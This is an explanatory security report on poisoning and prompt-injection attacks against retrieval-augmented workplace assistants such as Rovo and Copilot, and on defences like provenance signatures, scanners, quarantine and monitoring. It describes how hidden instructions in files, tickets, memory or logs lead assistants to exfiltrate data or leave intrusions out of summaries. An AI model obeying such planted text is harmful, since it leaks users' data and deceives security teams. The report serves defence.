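PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack in which a user finds a guide online, uploads it to Rovo and asks for help organising some Jira tickets. Hidden text in the guide makes Rovo collect tickets and Confluence pages and open a web address that contains their text. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes an attack that uses a link to open Rovo with the attacker's instructions already entered, as though the user had typed them.

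| | Hidden text in a file | Crafted link |
|---|---|---|
| Published by | PromptArmor | Varonis |
| What the victim does | Uploads the file and makes an ordinary request | Clicks the link while logged in |
| What the researchers took | Jira tickets and Confluence documents | A private access key from a Confluence page, among other data |
| Reported to Atlassian | 23 May 2026 | 4 November 2025 |
| Status | No confirmed fix by 8 August 2026 | Fixed on 8 July 2026 |

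*One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, a public bug report by loacker, gives the dates for the link. Atlassian paid a $6,000 reward and took about eight months to fix the flaw. loacker also demonstrated the attack on files and emails that Rovo could reach through connectors to SharePoint and Outlook. A connector puts Norvale's SharePoint files within reach of the same attack as its wiki, though Norvale might think of the two as separate.

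PromptArmor says Atlassian thanked it for the report and assigned a case number, but sent nothing further in over two months. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, could not establish whether the July fix had any effect on the attack through documents. PromptArmor also found that its attack still worked after an administrator switched off Rovo's web search. The setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but not from opening a URL. So far PromptArmor is the only source for this finding.

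An administrator who relied on that setting, or on permissions, would have misjudged the risk. Atlassian says that Rovo enforces each user's existing access controls. Both attacks are consistent with that claim, because Rovo sent out only data that the victim was allowed to read. Varonis recommends disconnecting unused sources and preventing Rovo from accessing legal, financial and personnel data. At Norvale, disconnecting the procurement wiki would remove both a place where attackers could hide instructions and text they could steal, and employees would lose very little.

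PromptArmor calls its attack "zero-click", which is misleading because the victim has to upload the file. More importantly, PromptArmor demonstrated the attack with an uploaded file, not with a document Rovo had retrieved from a store. It states that support tickets and connected sources would also work, which is likely given how the attack works.

A 2025 demonstration came closer to the case of a neglected store. Willison relays a report by the security company Cato Networks of an attack on another Atlassian product, which lets outside AI assistants work with Jira and Confluence. An outsider submits a support ticket containing hidden instructions. When an employee later asks an assistant to process the ticket, the assistant follows the instructions with the employee's privileges. It can then copy internal data into the ticket, where the outsider reads it. Because the attack needs no web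 address, a firm that blocked its assistant from the internet would still be exposed if the assistant could write to a ticket that a customer can see.

### How often such attacks succeed

EchoLeak and the Rovo attacks each show that a sequence of steps worked, but not how often. *Rag 'n Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024) measured success rates in complete RAG systems. The store held one genuine document for each of 119 questions, 3,000 unrelated documents, and one planted document for the question under attack. In the standard set-up, the system retrieved six chunks and the model Llama 3 8B wrote the answers.

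| Planted document | Only the false answer | Both answers | Only the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Plain false document | 19% | 18% | 43% |
| False document that also repeats the question | 39% | 19% | 39% |

The remaining responses contained neither answer. The researchers put the typical success rate at about 40% across the attacks and settings they tried, or up to 60% if responses containing both answers count as successes.

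These rates are well below the 97% in PoisonedRAG, mainly because the attacker planted one document instead of five and a genuine document usually contradicted the false one. In a smaller test with 20 questions, De Stefano and colleagues planted six false documents per question. The attacks succeeded about 60% of the time when there was one genuine document and about 45% when there were four.

Changing the system's settings helped only partly. The researchers combined the settings that had done best separately, including 12 retrieved chunks and GPT-4 as the model. With a plain false document in the store, the share of correct answers rose from 43% to 69%. But the share of purely false answers stayed about the same, at 21%, so most of the gain came from having fewer ambiguous or missing answers.

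The paper studies indirect prompt manipulation, but its planted documents mostly state false answers rather than give the model orders, so its results can't be applied directly to hidden instructions. Extra copies of the correct answer helped against false ones, whereas RoyChowdhury and colleagues' forged reports suppressed correct information even when genuine documents outnumbered them by 100 to one. Norvale shouldn't expect a large amount of correct material in its handbook to outweigh a sentence that tells the assistant not to use the handbook.

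The 2026 cases provide some evidence about newer systems, but less than they might seem to. Varonis reports that in most of its tests it took little or no persuasion to get Rovo to follow the attacker's instructions. But the crafted link put those instructions where the user's own request belongs, and a model is supposed to obey the user, so the result shows a badly designed entry point. PromptArmor's attack is better evidence about models because the instruction was inside a document and the user had asked for something else. It shows that a major vendor's assistant could still fail this way in 2026, but not how many attempts PromptArmor needed.

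### Memory and logs as stores

Some assistants save notes for later conversations, such as a user's job or preferred format. This long-term memory is another data store, and the assistant writes to it. Suppose Norvale's assistant has such a memory. It retrieves a wiki page with a hidden instruction to remember that a supplier's email counts as confirmation, and it saves this as a note. A month later, an administrator finds and deletes the page, but the note remains and can affect answers about payments.

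The assistant's memory is monitored even less than the old wiki. The wiki sends edit notices to a mailbox that nobody opens, but a note in memory may produce no notice at all. The note also appears to come from the assistant, so the contractor's name is lost. The rule about dropping privileges would fail here too, unless the assistant recorded which documents led to each note. If the system loads every note into every conversation, a planted note would reach the model even if it didn't resemble the user's question.

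In the ConfusedPilot example, the assistant's output also becomes its later input, through the director's planning document. But there a person decided to save the text and might have noticed that it was wrong, a check that is missing when an assistant saves its own notes. Varonis lists memory among the places where an attack can enter, alongside emails, web pages and knowledge bases.

Security logs are a less obvious place to hide instructions. To be useful for investigating attacks, logs have to record what outsiders do, including text that outsiders type. If someone without an account types an instruction into the username field on Norvale's login page, the server may log it as part of the failed login. If the security team later asks an assistant to summarise the day's suspicious events, the model reads that text, and an instruction to leave out certain events could hide an intrusion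 from the team.

David C recommends logging enough to spot an attack, potentially including the model's full input and output. But a full log will also contain any hidden instructions the model received. These are harmless when people or simple search tools read the log, but a second model used to summarize it could follow them, just as the first could. That model should have low privileges, and someone should check a sample of its summaries against the log.

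### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers carried out all the attacks described above, on test accounts or on systems they had built. Microsoft reported no known use of EchoLeak against customers, and the published record of ShadowLeak contains no evidence of real victims. Neither Rovo disclosure reports a real attack, though The Hacker News notes that this doesn't show that none took place.

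The vendors' statements are some evidence, because Microsoft runs Copilot's servers and can look for signs that a firm like Norvale would never see. The lack of reports from victims is much weaker evidence, because victims may not notice the theft. A victim of EchoLeak would have seen an ordinary answer, perhaps with a missing picture. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user who returned to the conversation later found the suggested ticket changes but no trace of the theft.

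Researchers generally look for flaws in well-known products, report them and wait for a fix before publishing, so most attacks on the public record had already been blocked when they were published. The document attack on Rovo is an exception, since PromptArmor said the product was still vulnerable when it published the attack. An assistant that a firm has built for itself, like Norvale's, may have no outside researchers testing it and no vendor to fix it.

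## Checks before a document is indexed

Norvale's connector copies everything in the wiki at 2:00 every night. If the fraudster saves a forged page at 1:55, clerks can get its false procedure from the assistant the next morning. Norvale has no admission check, which is a test that a new or changed document must pass before the system indexes it. A text that fails the check never reaches the model, however persuasive it is. Before any document arrives, though, Norvale chooses which stores to connect.

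### Choosing which stores to connect

An inventory lists every store the assistant can search, its owner, who can write to it and when someone last edited it. The index is a better place to start than asking each team to name its stores, because it holds the address of each page so that the assistant can link to it. If Norvale's IT department asked its teams, probably nobody would mention the procurement wiki, but an administrator who grouped the index's chunks by address would find it in minutes. A list built this way would still miss any store that the assistant queries live without indexing, and it wouldn't show that a buyer had pasted wiki text into training slides.

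Each store also needs a named owner. The wiki's recorded owner has left, so Norvale would do better to assign ownership to a role, such as head of accounts payable, and hand it over whenever the person in that role leaves. Automatic checks mostly can't detect that the contractor's comment is wrong. An owner who knows the subject can, but only if they read the edit.

Norvale can next check whether the assistant needs the store at all. Disconnecting the abandoned procurement wiki and deleting its chunks would remove the 2019 procedure and the contractor's comment from the index without anyone examining a page. It would also stop anyone from using the contractor's forgotten account to poison the assistant. For a store like this, disconnection is probably the easiest effective control. However, it would leave the copies in the slides and the ticket system, and it could remove something useful,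 such as the only instructions for returning a faulty instrument to one supplier. Norvale could move that page to the handbook first.

Mailboxes and ticket systems are harder, because outsiders are supposed to write to them. Norvale could index the solutions its support agents write and leave out the customers' messages. This would block a hidden instruction in a ticket unless an agent copied it into the solution.

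### Recording where a text came from

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to use authoritative sources where they can and to track provenance, the record of where data came from, who changed it and when. They want this record to be signed and append-only, so that people can add entries but can't secretly alter old ones. One common method is to store a fingerprint of each entry in the next one, so that if someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the stored one.

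In *RAGtrap* (2026), Kapelinski and Kreutz record each chunk's address, its supplier, a fingerprint of its text, the verdicts of any detectors and the time it was indexed. They record the supplier separately from the address because one compromised supplier can supply content to many pages.

Other checks depend on a provenance record, though the record doesn't block anything by itself. If Norvale recorded which account last edited each page, it could hold back new edits from former employees' accounts, which would stop the fraudster's page. The record is less useful for copied text. It would list the training slides under the buyer who made them in 2020, without showing that the procedure came from a 2019 wiki page.

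OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security advice, maintains a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. According to Kapelinski and Kreutz, the list's entry on data and model poisoning recommends tracking the origin of data, validating unverified sources and keeping versions of datasets. A separate entry on vector and embedding weaknesses, which deals with RAG directly, advises operators to accept documents only from trusted sources and to check them for hidden text before adding them.

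### What a valid signature proves

The fingerprint in these records is a hash, a fixed-length number computed from the text. Changing one digit of an account number produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two texts with the same hash. If Norvale stored a hash for each chunk and recomputed it at every retrieval, it would detect edits an intruder made directly in the vector database, unless the intruder could also replace the stored hash.

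A digital signature prevents this. The signer computes it from the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. An intruder without the private key can't produce a valid signature for the altered text. Kapelinski and Kreutz point out that a signed record remains valid even if someone attaches it to a different chunk, so the system must also recompute the chunk's hash.

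The table applies to a setup in which the wiki signs each edit on behalf of the logged-in user and the system checks the signature and the hash.

| What happened | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| An intruder changed a chunk in the index | Fails |
| An intruder added a chunk to the index without a key | Fails |
| The fraudster edited the wiki through the contractor's account | Passes |
| An employee made an honest mistake | Passes |
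| The procurement team wrote a procedure in 2019 that is now out of date | Passes |

A valid signature shows which key someone used to sign a document and that the text hasn't changed since. It can't show whether the text is true or whether the account's real owner signed it. The NSA sheet similarly notes that content credentials, which are signed metadata about a file's origin and edits, don't by themselves establish that the content is true.

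Kapelinski and Kreutz describe another defence from 2026 that attaches signed statements of origin to documents. Its developer reported that no attack succeeded across five levels of attacker, but that 17.5% succeeded when an insider edited an existing document. The defence also gave trusted sources more weight and looked for contradictions between documents, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the signatures. Kapelinski and Kreutz could not test the defence because its code was unavailable. Still, signatures should be worst at stopping an attacker who already has permission to edit, as Norvale's fraudster does.

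Signed documents also don't guarantee that an answer follows the sources it cites. *ProvenAI* (2026) notes that passages an answer doesn't cite can still influence it, even when every retrieved document is authentic and every citation is genuine. For example, Norvale's assistant could cite the signed handbook but take its advice from the contractor's comment.

### Applying advice written for training data

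The NSA sheet covers data used to train or operate AI systems, but much of its detailed advice assumes a dataset that someone assembles and checks before training. Norvale's stores change every day, so some of the advice needs adapting.

| Advice in the sheet | How it fits a store that changes daily |
|---|---|
| Sign the original data, and have each person sign their own changes (specified for data that affects a model's parameters) | Workable for a handbook with a few authors, but not for email from strangers |
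| Discard downloaded data if its hash has changed | Too strict, because every legitimate update changes the hash; a mismatch should lead to a review |
| Before ingestion, verify as far as possible that data contains nothing malicious or inaccurate | Fits, but someone has to repeat it for each change, and spotting inaccuracy takes knowledge of the subject |
| Check the database's certificate before a training run, and abort the run if the check fails | The assistant has no single run to abort, so it must leave out the text or decline to answer |
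| Keep data in an append-only database where feasible | Suits the log of changes, but the index must allow deletion; the sheet accepts that old material may have to go |
| Add genuine data to outnumber poisoned examples | The sheet limits this to training; in RAG, extra correct documents do little against a claim that they are obsolete |

Leaving out text that fails a check can silently remove the correct procedure, as with the expired certificate. An attacker could cause this on purpose by damaging the handbook's signature. For payment questions, Norvale should make the assistant say that it can't verify its source.

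The advice on snapshots applies better here. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times, so an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied and have the edit captured before anyone corrects it. The sheet calls this frontrunning and cites an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Norvale's connector also runs at a known time. The fraudster could change the wiki at 1:55 and restore it at 2:05. The index would then contain the false text for a whole day, while the wiki looked normal to anyone who opened it.

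To counter frontrunning, the agencies suggest copying pages in random order, or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them. Norvale could run the connector at random times and index only versions that had not changed for 24 hours. The agencies acknowledge that such measures rely on trusted curators who can spot malicious edits. On a wiki that nobody reads, no one would catch the forged page during those 24 hours, and the connector would then index it.

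The sheet also warns that anyone can buy an expired web address and replace its content. It says an effective attack on one large image dataset could cost as little as $60. Norvale faces the same risk with any outside website that its connector copies. A changed hash would show that the content was different but not that the site had a new owner, so the inventory should also record who controls each site.

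### 42 attacks and four defences

The survey by Xu and colleagues counted 42 papers on attacks that start in the data store, but only four on defences that work mainly there. Two of those four, *RAG-Forensics* and *Who Taught the Lie?*, trace bad answers to the responsible texts after the harm is done. Only the other two, D-RAG and Proof-Carrying Answers, deal with document admission or provenance.

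For this count, the researchers searched five scholarly databases for work that first appeared between May 2020 and April 2026. They found 17,256 records, or 8,262 after removing duplicates. A language model screened the titles and abstracts and then the full texts, which left 552 eligible works. Experts chose 132 of these, and the researchers added three more by following citations, for a total of 135.

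The 42-to-4 ratio comes from a selected sample. The researchers left out about three quarters of the eligible works and chose the rest partly because each added a distinct mechanism or setting. They say the counts show broad patterns and aren't exact measurements of the field. The ratio also depends on how they classified each paper, since a paper counts only at the stage where its main method acts. They list the defence with the 17.5% result among those that act after retrieval. According to Kapelinski and Kreutz, the first version of that paper signed documents at ingestion and a later version addresses a different problem. Reclassifying one paper would raise the number of defences from four to five.

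The search also required each paper to mention retrieval-augmented generation or a related term, so it would have missed general work on reviewing accounts, approving edits and managing records, which could protect Norvale's wiki just as well. The count is therefore good evidence that RAG researchers have neglected the store, but weaker evidence that firms have no way to protect it. Xu and colleagues call for more work on admission, provenance, monitoring and repair.

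### A vote by experts

*D-RAG* (Andersen, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single store with several communities, each made up of experts on one subject. A member who wants to add a text submits it with its sources. The other members compare the text with its sources and vote, and it enters the database if at least 70% of the members approve. The system then records hashes of the text and its sources on a blockchain, a shared append-only ledger that no single member controls.

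The votes are secret. Each member encrypts a 1 for approval or a 0 for rejection, using a scheme in which multiplying the encrypted votes gives the encrypted total. The members then jointly decrypt only that total. If eight of ten experts approve, everyone learns that the total is 8 and the text passes, but nobody learns which two rejected it. The proposer is also anonymous, and proves that they belong to the community without giving their name.

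A vote could stop a forgery that a signature would let through. The fraudster could write to Norvale's wiki with one stolen account, but in a community of ten he would have to deceive or control seven people. However, D-RAG deliberately hides who proposed a text, whereas the NSA sheet calls for the person who made each change to sign it. Anonymity may prevent bias among scientists judging each other's work, but Norvale would want to know which employee had proposed a false payment procedure.

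The experiments don't show whether D-RAG keeps out poisoned documents. Andersen and colleagues measured how well a language model ranked documents and how long parts of the system took to run. Creating and checking the cryptographic proofs and votes took less than 0.6 seconds with up to 100 members, but that excludes the time experts need to read the text. If 500 chunks changed at Norvale each day and ten experts each spent two minutes on every chunk, the reviews would take about 167 hours of work a day. The method suits a small collection that rarely changes. Even there, experts would have approved the procurement procedure in 2019 because it was correct at the time.

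*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a different system with almost the same name, dRAG, which leaves documents with their owners and keeps a public score of each source's reliability. According to *TrustRAG* (2026), a paper on a related system, these scores change with user feedback and with estimates of how much each sentence mattered to an answer. A bad source must therefore influence some answers before its score can fall.

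### Proof-Carrying Answers

Shivani Shukla and Himanshu Joshi proposed Proof-Carrying Answers in 2025. In their system, each chunk in an answer comes with proof that it belongs to an approved collection and hasn't changed since the collection was signed. If a proof fails, the system gives no answer.

The proof uses a Merkle tree, a way of combining many hashes into one. For a collection of four chunks with hashes h1 to h4, the system hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, and h3 and h4 together to get h34. It then hashes h12 and h34 together to get the root, and the operator signs only the root. To prove that chunk 3 belongs to the collection, the system supplies h4 and h12. Anyone can hash the chunk, combine the result with h4 and then with h12, and check that this gives the signed root. For a million chunks, a proof needs only about 20 hashes, because each extra level doubles the number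 of chunks the tree can cover.

*TrustRAG* notes that the design relies on a single signer and a fixed snapshot of the collection. Every edit at Norvale would change the root, so somebody would have to sign a new one after each nightly run. Recomputing the root takes little compute, but someone has to decide whether the new snapshot is safe to sign. If the connector signed it automatically, the fraudster's page would receive a valid proof after the next nightly run.

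In Mindstone's *Proof-Carrying Answers (PCA)*, the transcript of a talk presenting the system, the speaker acknowledges this limit, saying that the method detects tampering that occurs after the collection is committed but misses text that was already corrupt. The speaker hopes it will stop about 58–60% of attacks but doesn't explain where the figure comes from, so it is better treated as a guess. At Norvale, the share of attacks stopped would depend on whether attackers altered the index itself or wrote to the stores that feed it.

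### What a scanner can find

A content scanner can check a document's text for white letters on a white background, invisible characters, passwords or phrases addressed to a language model. It should scan both the text that the connector extracts and the page people see, since an attacker can hide words that appear only in the extracted version. The *PhantomText Toolkit*, listed by Xu and colleagues, is a set of attacks that hide text in this loading step.

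Scanners are much worse at finding plausible falsehoods. The contractor's comment is an ordinary English sentence with no hidden text and no command to the assistant. A scanner that flagged every instruction would flag most of the finance handbook. Xu and colleagues warn of the same problem with many defences that look for abnormal text, because recent attacks use fluent text that fits the collection.

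Even a good scanner can produce too many alarms if bad chunks are rare. Suppose one detects 95% of bad chunks (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. The expected number of alarms is:

alarms = 0.95 × bad chunks + 0.01 × good chunks

If Norvale's index had 1,000,000 chunks, of which 10 were bad, the scanner would find 9.5 of the bad chunks on average and raise about 10,000 false alarms. If the same 10 bad chunks arrived in one night among 500 changed ones, scanning only the changed chunks would still find 9.5 on average but raise only 4.9 false alarms, for a total of about 14 alarms. At two minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need roughly 334 hours for the full index and half an hour for the changed chunks.

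The comparison assumes that all 10 bad chunks arrive on the same night. The last column below spreads them over a year of 250 working days, with 500 chunks changed each day.

| | Whole index, scanned once | Changes from one night | Changes from one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks scanned | 1,000,000 | 500 | 125,000 |
| Bad chunks among them | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bad chunks found, on average | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
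| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 5 | about 1,250 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.09% | 66% | 0.75% |

When the attacks are spread out, more than 99% of the alarms are false, and a reviewer who sees five a day may stop taking them seriously. Still, checking them takes a manageable ten minutes or so a day, and the reviewer can act before clerks see the text. Both points favour scanning changes as they arrive over repeatedly scanning everything.

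Scanning only the changed chunks works if the system identifies changes correctly. If it splits pages into 100-word chunks, adding one word at the top of a page shifts every later boundary and changes the hashes of all the following chunks. The system could then rescan a whole handbook because of one small correction. It would avoid this by comparing the old and new versions of the page before splitting it.

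Even with a 95% detection rate, at least one of the 10 bad chunks would get through about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10), assuming the detections are independent. The CorruptRAG experiments showed that one planted text can be enough for an attack to succeed. The detection rate would also be well below 95% against an attacker who can test wording on a copy of the scanner.

Scanning only the changes misses whatever is already in the index. Nobody has edited the wiki procedure since 2023 or the contractor's comment since 2021, so neither would be scanned. Norvale could treat every page as new when it first connects a store, and review the stores it has already connected one at a time. If the procurement wiki had 1,200 chunks, a full scan would raise about 12 false alarms, which would take at most an hour to check. The scanner would probably still pass both wrong texts, so someone who knows the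 current procedure would need to read the payment pages. Expiry dates could prompt that review for pages that nobody edits.

### Quarantine and human approval

Flagging a suspicious document does little if it is indexed anyway. Kapelinski and Kreutz's prototype records detection results without acting on them, and they recommend that a working system quarantine suspect chunks. A quarantined document stays out of the index until someone decides whether to admit it.

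Norvale also has to decide what the assistant should use while a flagged page is in quarantine. If someone edits the handbook's payment procedure and the scanner flags the new version, keeping the old one in the index is usually safer, because a forger then can't remove the correct procedure by triggering an alarm. But if finance changed the procedure to stop a fraud in progress, the old version is dangerous, and the assistant should tell the clerk to contact finance. In a neglected store, suspect pages could also stay in quarantine for years unless someone is responsible for clearing it.

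Norvale could require human approval for changes to the most dangerous topics, such as bank details, chemical safety and emergency shutdowns, even when the scanner finds nothing. If 20 of the 500 daily changes concern these topics and each takes five minutes to review, the reviews take an hour and 40 minutes a day. The approver should work in the relevant department and not be the person who made the edit. A finance employee who saw the fraudster's page would know that it contradicts the handbook, even though its signature was valid and its wording looked normal.

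Approval works only if the right pages reach the approver. A rule that flagged the phrase "bank details" would miss the handbook's procedure, which refers to "payee master data", and a fraudster could use similar wording to avoid review. Norvale could instead require approval for every change in certain stores, such as the finance handbook, and bar payment procedures from all the others. It would still need a way to recognise a payment procedure posted in the wrong place. A tired approver may also accept a convincing forgery, especially one presented as an update to an old rule. For changes to payment procedures, the approver should therefore confirm with the finance director outside the document system.

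## Monitoring and filtering retrieved documents

Suppose the fraudster's page passes Norvale's admission checks and enters the index. The harm it does then depends largely on how long it stays there. The expected number of corrupted answers is:

corrupted answers = relevant questions per day × share in which the retriever returns the bad chunk × share of those in which the model adopts it × days of exposure

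Exposure time runs from when a forged page enters the index until it is completely removed. Suppose employees ask 20 questions a day about supplier payments, the retriever returns the forged page for 90% of them, and the model repeats its claim in 80% of those cases. The assistant then gives an average of 14.4 corrupted answers a day, or about 1,310 over 91 days and 43 over three days.

These inputs are invented. Researchers have measured both shares on public test questions, and the results vary widely by attack and system. The table uses the same 20 questions a day but replaces the product of the two shares (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) with success rates from Korn's experiments.

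| Attack and system | Combined share | Corrupted answers in 91 days | In 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 72% | 1,310 | 43 |
| CorruptRAG, vanilla system | 81.9% | 1,491 | 49 |
| Plain false passage, vanilla system | 30.7% | 559 | 18 |
| Plain false passage, agentic system | 9.4% | 171 | 6 |

Norvale has to count the questions itself. Exposure time is harder to estimate. RoyChowdhury and colleagues timed how long Copilot kept using a deleted file, which covers only the last stage of exposure, after someone has found the file. The poisoning experiments don't measure how long a bad page would go unnoticed in a real firm.

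Cutting exposure from 91 days to three reduces the number of corrupted answers about thirtyfold in every row. This reduction also applies to the 2019 wiki page, since the calculation doesn't depend on anyone's intent. But the fraudster needs only one clerk to act on one answer, so three days may still be too long for payment questions.

### What the log must record

If a clerk reports a wrong answer, asking the assistant the same question again may not reproduce it, because the connector may have changed the index overnight. Norvale can reconstruct the answer only if the system recorded these items when the assistant answered.

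| Item | What it lets Norvale establish |
|---|---|
| User and time | Who received the answer and may need a warning |
| Question as typed | Which wording brought up the bad chunk |
| Identifier and version of every retrieved chunk | What text the model received, even if someone has edited the page since |
| Score of each chunk | Whether the bad chunk ranked first by a wide or narrow margin |
| Answer | What the user read |
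| Citations | Which sources the user could have checked |

The log should record the version of each retrieved document, because an attacker could alter a page and restore it right after the connector copies it. A hash would reveal that the indexed text differs from the current page, but only a saved copy would show what the indexed text said. The log also has to include chunks that the answer didn't cite, since they may have influenced it. If a filter removes chunks before the model sees them, the log should list those too. Otherwise, staff might not notice when the filter mistakenly removes a legitimate document, such as the finance handbook.

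### Warning signs

A log can also reveal a bad document before anyone complains. A new chunk that suddenly ranks first for many different questions is one sign, so Norvale could count first places each week and look at any chunk whose count jumps. This might expose text aimed at a whole topic, though a useful new handbook would cause the same jump. Zou and colleagues found that planted texts rarely turn up for questions the attacker hasn't targeted, so this check would probably miss the fraudster's page.

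Another sign is a dormant chunk that becomes active. An alert for any chunk that the retriever returns for the first time in a year would have pointed to the salary spreadsheet on the day of the technician's question, although the technician would already have seen the answer. Such an alert can also have an innocent cause, such as a stocktaking procedure that people need every December. In a newly connected store every chunk is dormant, so the alert would help little for the first few months.

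Fixed test questions are a more direct check. Norvale's finance team could write 50 questions with correct answers and have a program ask the assistant all of them every morning after the 2:00 connector run. The morning after the forgery arrived, the answer about bank details would leave out the phone call, and the team could remove the page before most clerks started work. This would cut exposure from months to hours for forgeries that change the answer to a question on the list.

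The model may word a correct answer differently each day, so the program should look for the required facts, such as the phone call and the second approver. It could also compare the retrieved chunks, which usually vary less than the answer's wording. A trigger-based attack tied to one supplier's name would go undetected unless a test question named that supplier. Somebody also has to keep the expected answers current. If finance changes the procedure but doesn't update the test, the program will raise an alarm when the assistant gives the right answer.

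Norvale could also check whether its stores disagree. Checking every question would produce too many alerts about old pages, but checking only 50 test questions would keep the number manageable. If the program searched each store separately, it would find the handbook's procedure, which the combined search misses. An alert about the old wiki would be valid because the wiki contradicts the handbook.

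These signs can appear even when a bad text looks normal, so Xu and colleagues recommend building defences on provenance, behaviour across questions or a text's influence on the answer. They offer this as a direction for research, so it is unclear how well such signals would work in an ordinary firm.

### The gap in Copilot's audit log

All of this assumes that the log is complete. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training and monitoring company Pistachio, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes read a file without recording it in the audit log. In *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he explains that the log normally showed when Copilot had opened a file to summarise it, but showed nothing when he asked for a summary without a link to the file. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes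 the fault slightly more narrowly, as missing details about SharePoint files in Copilot's audit events.

Korman found the log unreliable by chance while testing a product that relied on it, which suggests that ordinary users could cause the gap by accident. An employee about to join a competitor could also have used the gap to read files unnoticed.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. It did not assign a CVE number, the public identifier for a known security flaw, because customers didn't have to install anything. According to Korman, Microsoft said it had no plans to tell customers. Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw and that Korman published it because the company would not. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported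 the same problem a year earlier.

Microsoft's reason makes sense for a flaw that does no further harm once the vendor has fixed it. But firms couldn't learn from the fix which earlier entries were missing. A firm investigating a leak from June 2025 might find no log entry for a file and conclude that nobody had opened it through Copilot. It would have no reason to doubt this unless it knew about the flaw.

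The case is also relevant to planted documents. In one of RoyChowdhury and colleagues' attacks, a forged report included an instruction telling Copilot not to cite it. Korman made a similar request in his own prompt, so his test doesn't show that an instruction inside a document would have affected the log in the same way. Still, the behaviour suggests that the log entry depended in some way on the link in the answer. A safer design would have the retriever write the log entry before the model receives any text, so that nothing the model reads or writes can change it.

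A working log can also fail later. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Microsoft's tool for building AI agents failed to log certain administrative actions between at least 29 August and 25 September 2025. These included changes to sharing, authentication and logging itself. Microsoft fixed the logging by 5 October, but for two of the four affected event types it later became unreliable again and was still unreliable in March 2026. Norvale could catch such failures by checking each morning that all 50 of its daily test questions appear in the log.

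Storage periods also limit how far back an organisation can trace answers. Microsoft automatically records Copilot interactions for organisations that have auditing switched on. It also records interactions with other companies' AI applications, charging by use and keeping the records for 180 days. If Norvale relied on the paid service and discovered that a bad page had been in the index for two years, it could reconstruct only about the last six months of answers.

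### The privacy cost

A log of employees' questions can reveal more about them than the documents do. Someone might ask Norvale's assistant how much sick leave the firm allows for depression, or how to report a manager. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* warns that showing such text to administrators in a general audit log would be a major privacy violation. An attacker who took over an administrator's account could also collect company secrets from the log. Splunk sells log analysis software, so it has little commercial reason to exaggerate the drawbacks of logging.

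If the log stores the text of retrieved chunks, it becomes another data store with copies of restricted documents. An administrator who is not allowed to open the salary spreadsheet could read its contents in the record of the technician's question.

Norvale could reduce this problem by splitting the log. A general log could hold the chunk identifiers and dates needed to count first-place rankings and dormant chunks, along with the fixed test questions, which involve no real users. Names, questions and answers could go into a separate encrypted log that two people must agree to open, and only to reconstruct a particular answer. Deleting this second log early would protect employees but make old errors impossible to reconstruct, so Norvale would have to choose a retention period that covers a plausible exposure time.

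### Detecting poison from the model's activations

Monitoring usually finds a bad document after it has affected some answers. Researchers have also built detectors that try to catch it while the system is answering.

Each layer of a language model produces a set of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) found in *RevPRAG* that activations follow different patterns for poisoned and correct answers. Their detector takes the activations of the last input token from every layer. A small neural network, trained on labelled examples, converts them into an embedding in which poisoned answers lie close together and far from correct ones. The detector then finds the nearest of 100 labelled examples and gives the new answer the same label.

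Across the tests, RevPRAG detected about 96% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7.5% of correct ones. It worked about as well when one of the five retrieved texts was planted as when all five were. The check took about 0.002 seconds. At 2,000 answers a day, however, even a 1% false alarm rate would give Norvale about 20 false alarms a day, most of them on days with no attack.

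The method needs access to the model's activations, so Norvale could use it with a model on its own servers but not with one that a vendor offers only as an online service. Tan and colleagues trained the detector on examples from three known methods of producing poison and tested it against the same three. Their experiments don't show whether it would flag an answer based on the 2019 wiki page, because in that case the model is faithfully repeating a genuine document.

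### Counting words

A filter that works on the retrieved text itself doesn't need access to the model. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, observed that PoisonedRAG's texts concentrate many words related to the question and the false answer in a small space. Their FilterRAG has a small language model answer the question from each retrieved text alone. It then calculates:

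frequency density = occurrences in the text of words similar to those in the question or answer ÷ number of different words in the text

FilterRAG removes any text with a density of 0.2 or more. With GPT-4o on HotpotQA, it reduced the attack success rate from 93% to 9%. The measured rate was also 9% without any poisoned texts, because the automatic count sometimes matched the false answer by chance. Accuracy with FilterRAG was 82%, compared with 91% for a clean store. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, uses a trained classifier that combines density with other measurements. It kept accuracy at 90%.

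The threshold strongly affects the result, as this test on MS-MARCO with GPT-4 shows.

| Threshold | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 28% |

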